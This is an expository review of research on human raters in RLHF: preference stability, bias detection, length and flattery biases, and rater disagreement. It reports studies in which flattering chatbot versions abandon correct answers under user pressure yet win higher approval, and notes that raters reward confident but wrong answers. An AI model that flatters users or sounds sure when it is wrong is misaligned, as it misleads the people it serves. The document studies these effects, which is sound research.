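The same stubbornness can reveal the user's bias. Biechy and colleagues consider an observer who makes an option fail several times in a row and then checks whether the user still picks it. For example, a user whose belief is equivalent to having seen 5 successes and 1 failure expects the option to succeed about 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate falls to 5 out of 22, or 23%, and they will probably switch. A strongly biased user who perceives all 16 as successes raises their estimate to 21 out of 22, or 95%, and keeps choosing the option.

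Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the user is confident enough and the bias strong enough, the observer can reduce this test's error rate to a chosen target with a finite number of forced failures. In one simulated case, the theorem guaranteed at least 95% accuracy after 260 failures, but about 16 were enough in practice. In a gentler version, the observer can't force the user to pick the option and makes it fail only when the user picks it. This took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced only about 10 failures because they soon stopped picking the option. With a weaker bias, the gentler version could miss the target even after 600 rounds.

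The test can't detect a user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success ($v=0$). This user recognizes the forced failures and reacts just as the matching unbiased user would. But the bias does little harm to the ranking, since $u$ exceeds $v$ as long as the user notices any successes. The reversed user in the last column of the table should be easier to detect, because forced failures would look like successes 80% of the time and make the option more attractive. Biechy and colleagues give no guarantee for fixed biases with $v$ above zero. They leave open which tests would identify those biases and whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

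The observer must know how strong the user's initial beliefs were. An unbiased user who had seen 50 successes and 10 failures would also expect an 83% success rate, but after 16 forced failures their estimate would still be 66%. If they sensibly carried on, the test would wrongly label them biased. Biechy and colleagues add that real people may persist out of habit, for strategic reasons, or because their belief is correct.

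No people took part in these experiments, but Biechy and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B as both observer and user. As an observer, it was told when failures had been forced. In pairs of one biased and one unbiased user, it gave the biased user the higher suspicion score up to 92% of the time. Its yes-or-no verdicts were right at most 68% of the time, because its threshold for calling a user biased was poorly placed. As a user, it read a description of an option's track record and was then told that the option had failed. The better the record, the more often it reported a success instead, up to 35% of the time. It always reported real successes correctly.

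Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, because people would become frustrated, lose trust or leave. A test that detects a bias also doesn't correct it or make the person better off. They argue that developers should never fabricate outcomes, and should run such tests only when the person consents, little is at stake, and the person can check the evidence against their belief.

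## Do human raters meet these conditions?

The theorems so far depend on assumptions about the people who supply the data. Most of the experiments used simulated raters, which can be programmed to meet those assumptions. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that real raters break several of them. Some of these violations do little harm. For example, a rater who answers the same question differently on two days may be behaving as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

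### Is there a preference to report?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether raters have preferences about the answers they judge. In their model, a rater's preference $\theta$ on an item is 1 or 0 depending on which way the rater leans, and $\varnothing$ if the rater has no preference. The analyst sees only a response $r(x,c)$ to item $x$ under conditions $c$, such as the wording of the question or the order of the answers. Raters have to respond even when $\theta=\varnothing$, so a single response can't show whether the rater has a preference. Several responses under different conditions can help, because a real preference should stay the same when irrelevant conditions change.

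Survey researchers have studied inconsistent answers for decades. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers.

The researchers looked for similar behaviour in two public datasets. In PRISM, people from dozens of countries chatted with language models in late 2023 and scored the replies out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. They found pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

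The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because in 392 of the 673 cases the two requests differed in a way that should have affected the score. In the other 281 cases, only the wording differed, and the two scores were more than 15 points apart in 29% of them and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to much the same request in different words.

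PRISM also contains 44 cases in which someone gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them. One rater scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14 cases, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive.

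These shares describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how often raters lack a preference. PRISM participants also scored up to four replies to an opening message together, so the same greeting may have earned 100 next to poor replies and 50 next to good ones. That difference would not affect a reward model trained on comparisons between replies to the same prompt.

### Are a few careless raters to blame?

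If a small group of raters caused most of the inconsistency, developers could simply remove them. To find out, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of the rater's scores, picked at random}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. A much lower ratio suggests that the rater has a settled view of the theme. Most raters had average ratios below 1, and these averages varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad raters. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation, so developers could not use them to screen raters.

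Raters with below-median ratios also judged the requests 13 points more harmful, on average, than the others did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings too permissive. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Drawing simulated panels of five from only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 requests, while drawing them from only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

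However, the ratio does not measure whether people repeat their answers. It will be high for someone who consistently finds one request in a theme harmless and another alarming, and low for someone who condemns the whole theme. Removing raters with high ratios could therefore remove the people who make the finest distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

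### How often should people repeat themselves?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests this more directly. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

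Under the Bradley-Terry model, people sometimes change their answers, so a low rate of agreement doesn't by itself contradict the model. If someone independently picks A with probability $p$ each time, they give the same answer twice with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The last two columns of the table show the choice probability and reward gap that would produce each result under this formula, assuming that all pairs in the same table row have the same gap and that there are no ties.

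| First answer | Same side three days later | Implied choice probability | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 71% | 0.9 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 85% | 1.7 |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 80% | 1.4 |

People with perfectly stable rewards could therefore behave like this. The implied gap is also about twice as large when people said "much better", as it should be, although the difference between 59% and 74% could be chance in a sample this small. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of those who didn't repeat their choice may have called it a tie instead of reversing it.

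People's broader wishes seem more stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 PRISM participants reread what they had written roughly 22 months earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. This probably overstates stability, because approving an old answer is easier than producing it again.

Changes in answers caused by a question's wording or order are more serious than random ones, because averaging doesn't remove them. Order may matter less than wording. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a PRISM survey that listed qualities of an AI's answers in random order and asked how important each was. A quality's position changed its average importance by at most 1.4 points out of 100, and the overall effect was not significant.

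Raters can also improve their answers when they rate the same items again. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored a set of texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, which was higher than either person's correlation with their own first scores. Their first scores were clearly not settled views, although the sample was not typical because it included texts on which they had originally disagreed strongly.

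Developers can measure instability cheaply by repeating items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a \$5,000 project would add \$250, though they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. But developers can't use repeats to detect that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, since each may give the same answers every time.

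Every theorem about recovering an objective assumes that the person has one. If some raters have no preference and click at random, they weaken the signal but don't favour either option. If their choices instead depend on the wording, the reward model learns about the wording, and a cautious rule like Bernheim and Rangel's can't rank the options.

### Do people reward what they say they want?

Several methods for separating preferences from biases rely on what people say about their own choices. Chen and colleagues tested how well such statements match behaviour, using 29,347 replies scored by 1,396 PRISM participants. They compared replies to the same prompt, so differences between prompts or between generous and harsh raters couldn't affect the results. The table shows how the score changed when one feature increased by one standard deviation and the other features stayed the same.

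| Feature of the reply | Change in score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Similarity to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Coherence | +1.6 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.1 |

Length had the largest effect, although the survey had not asked about it. Participants who said that a quality mattered more to them did not give detectably more weight to the text feature meant to measure it. But some of these features were poor measures, such as the count of numbers and capitalised words used for "factual and informative".

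Measuring each quality by how other participants perceived the model that wrote the reply gave a much better match. By this measure, people who cared more about a quality gave relatively higher scores to models that others thought were good at it. So people seem to reward the qualities they name, as people perceive them, but what they say reveals little about which features of the text create that perception.

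The reasons participants gave for particular choices also closely followed how well they thought the chosen reply did on the quality in question, and were almost unrelated to its length. A method that learns from reasons, like the one Hwang and colleagues tested on simulated cubes, would therefore learn that the reply was informative, not that it was long. Participants also perceived longer replies as more informative, and they may have been right. The median reply was only 57 words, so extra words could easily have added something useful. The data can't show whether length was a bias or a sign of quality.

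More specific questions help somewhat. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, so developers could ask about length directly. But this information raised the accuracy of predictions of people's choices by only 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%, while a better model of what raters have in common raised it by 1.11 points.

### Do raters share the same biases?

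The three-rater formula and Dawid and Skene's model both require that raters' errors be unrelated. If the effect of length in PRISM is a bias, raters clearly share it. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight on length has a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights are Gaussian, about 91% of people favour longer replies, other things being equal. The remaining 9% would not help Ng and colleagues' method exclude length. The method keeps only the factors that every rater uses, and people who penalise length are using it too.

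Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated length from content by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They tested padding, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 pairs of answers for each feature, and three people judged each pair. On average, people slightly disliked these features, with a correlation of −0.12 between having more of the feature and winning the comparison. For a strong reward model, the correlation was +0.36.

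Most of these biases were weaker in people than in the models trained on their choices. Natural data can produce this result even if raters choose well. In a sample of the models' training data, people preferred the answer with lists 65.5% of the time when only one answer had them, perhaps because it was better organised. The models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a similar problem when two qualities were correlated in training.

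People are biased toward lists too. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, which implies that people usually preferred the lists. Adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version always lost reduced the models' disagreement with people across all five features from 39.4% to 32.5%. This correction requires someone to decide in advance that the exaggerated version is worse.

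Flattery had little effect on people in these tests, who chose the flattering version only about half the time. But the opinions it flattered were not their own. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss their own views on three policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot, assigned at random. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be more flattering, and one to be less flattering. The fourth had no special instructions.

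In separate tests where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the accurate version ended up correct 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the unmodified version and 9% for the most flattering one. Yet participants were less satisfied with the accurate version than with any other, and gave it an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering version. Extra flattery didn't improve on the unmodified version, which was already quite agreeable.

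Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so participants didn't knowingly choose wrong answers. But if users do prefer agreement, asking more users would only confirm the preference. Having people rate answers to other people's opinions instead of their own might reduce it, as the results for flattery suggest, although no study here compared the two directly.

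The way raters work can also make their errors related. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measures agreement on the sentiment of tweets using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all the raters labelled within a minute of each other, and 33 points lower when the labels were more than a day apart. Perhaps the raters' standards drifted over time, or those who labelled tweets together discussed them. If they did, the three-rater formula would overestimate their accuracy, because some of their agreement would come from discussion.

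### Why do raters disagree?

A standard reward model treats disagreement between raters as noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets that keep each rater's judgement. In MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, raters preferred different answers in 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, which had three to five raters per pair, the figure was 24%. Both figures exclude pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference.

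The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one cause, and the table shows the most common ones.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| An error in an answer | 14% | 24% |
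| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that raters disagree mostly because they want different things, not because they make mistakes. The causes are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the texts, and the raters didn't confirm them.

The amount of disagreement is not evidence of different preferences either. Suppose that four raters want exactly the same thing and each picks the better answer 88% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a gap of 2. The probability that they don't all agree is

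$$1-0.88^4-0.12^4\approx 40\%,$$

which is about the share in MultiPref. Random slips are a less convincing explanation for pairs in which each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better. These made up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

Some disagreement between raters is only about whether one answer is better at all. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers left out one who agreed less with the others. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who preferred one answer. When two raters both preferred one answer, they agreed well (average kappa 0.68). A dataset that doesn't allow ties would turn many of these cases into apparent conflicts.

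Reward models tend to obscure disagreements between raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers in a pair differed by 1.57 on average when raters agreed on a preference, and by 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and some strongly preferred the other. A system trained on these scores would therefore learn one side's preference almost as strongly as a unanimous one. Models that gave each answer a distribution of scores were better at recognising pairs that divided raters.

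Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters want different things, pooled comparisons may not reveal which answer has the higher average value. Recording who made each judgement and repeating some questions would help. Ghafouri and colleagues add that raters may disagree because they understand "helpful" differently, in which case a developer should rewrite the question before trying to satisfy both sides.

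### What do raters overlook?

When raters see only part of what they are judging, or can't check it, they choose according to what they believe about it, and those beliefs may be wrong. Raters sometimes overlook even obvious failures. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a PRISM case in which a chatbot just repeated the user's message word for word, and the same rater scored this reply 91 on one occasion and 50 on another.

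Errors that sound plausible are harder to catch. Lamparth and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which raters were less likely to notice factual errors in text that sounded more assertive, and other work in which raters gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. These tendencies reward a system for sounding sure when it is wrong. Comparing raters doesn't reveal an error they all miss, and neither does asking them again, since a rater who believed a falsehood the first time will probably believe it again.

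Inattention is easier to model than false belief. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a rater judges a pair carefully with some probability, here called $\eta$, and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful rater would pick A with probability $p$, the rater's overall probability of picking A is

$$\eta p+\frac{1-\eta}{2}.$$

Noise reportedly affects more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets. One proposal is to check raters against their own earlier answers rather than an expert's, because an expert may disagree with a careful rater for legitimate reasons.

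Self-consistency has a limit, however. If the rater's two answers to the same question are independent, the probability that they match under this model is

$$\frac12+\frac{\eta^2(2p-1)^2}{2}.$$

This depends only on $\eta(2p-1)$, so weak preferences and poor attention can look the same. The 68% in the three-day test could come from people who were always careful and picked their favourite 80% of the time, or from people with absolute preferences who paid attention only 60% of the time.

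Questions with an obvious answer can distinguish the two explanations if raters are equally careful with ordinary questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used attention checks and other quality filters, which removed 151 of its 972 original judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters who pass such checks can still be inconsistent, so inattention is not the only problem. Attention checks also can't find errors that a careful rater lacks the knowledge to notice. For those, developers need expert raters or independent evidence of the correct answer.

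### Is the noise symmetric and constant?

Raters who guess when their attention lapses don't favour either answer, but their guesses make strong preferences look weaker. If raters are careful 80% of the time and guess at random otherwise, they will pick even a vastly better answer only 90% of the time. An analyst who assumes the plain Bradley-Terry model will then estimate a score gap of 2 as 1.4, and a gap of 6 as 2.2. A majority still picks the better answer in each pair, so a developer who needs only the order loses little information. But if raters pay less attention to long answers than to short ones, the same gap will produce a smaller majority between two long answers than between two short ones.

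The size of the noise seems to vary with the task. Ghafouri and colleagues found that scores varied wildly for routine greetings, where raters had little reason to prefer any response, and more moderately for contested questions. Chen and colleagues found that the weight on a feature also varied between conversations, for most features at least as much as it varied between people. Since participants had a median of only six conversations, estimates of a person's weights from two halves of their data had an average correlation of just 0.02. Correcting for differences in noise between raters requires much more data per person than this.

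Scores on a fixed scale can't have symmetric noise near its ends. If a rater thinks a request deserves 95 out of 100 for harm, a careless mistake can lower the score by far more than it can raise it. This could explain part of the link between inconsistency and permissive harm ratings. Comparisons avoid this problem because neither option has a maximum score.

Symmetric noise in comparisons would guarantee that the majority's choice has the higher average value, but it is much harder to test for because choice frequencies alone can't reveal it. Response times could reveal more in principle, but *ResponseRank* notes that they are noisy and also depend on the rater's usual speed and the complexity of the task. Symmetry therefore remains an assumption for real comparisons of chatbot answers.

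### Where ratings work well

Raters can agree closely on suitable tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers, and the correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.967. Agreement was close to 80% in *TaP* (2025), where people compared pairs of answers to 300 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF tasks probably meet the conditions they set out, particularly when one answer is clearly better.

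Group averages can be stable even if individuals are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The two sets of estimates had a reliability of about 0.97. This is good evidence that random noise had averaged out, but not evidence against a shared bias, which would appear in both halves. The same caution applies to the nine raters.

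Imperfect ratings can still improve a reward model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained a simple model to predict which answer participants preferred, using 291 pairs in which they had a clear preference. The model was right 72.8% of the time for people it had not seen in training, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked to judge the same pairs and an average of 58.8% for existing reward models. If people pick their favourite 85% of the time in such cases, as the repeat test implies, no model could do better than about 85%.

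The participants' choices also corrected a mistake that the automatic judges shared. The judges chose the answer with personal information much more often than the participants did. When the chatbot was told to use such information as much as possible, participants preferred the answer without it 49% of the time and the answer with it 35%.
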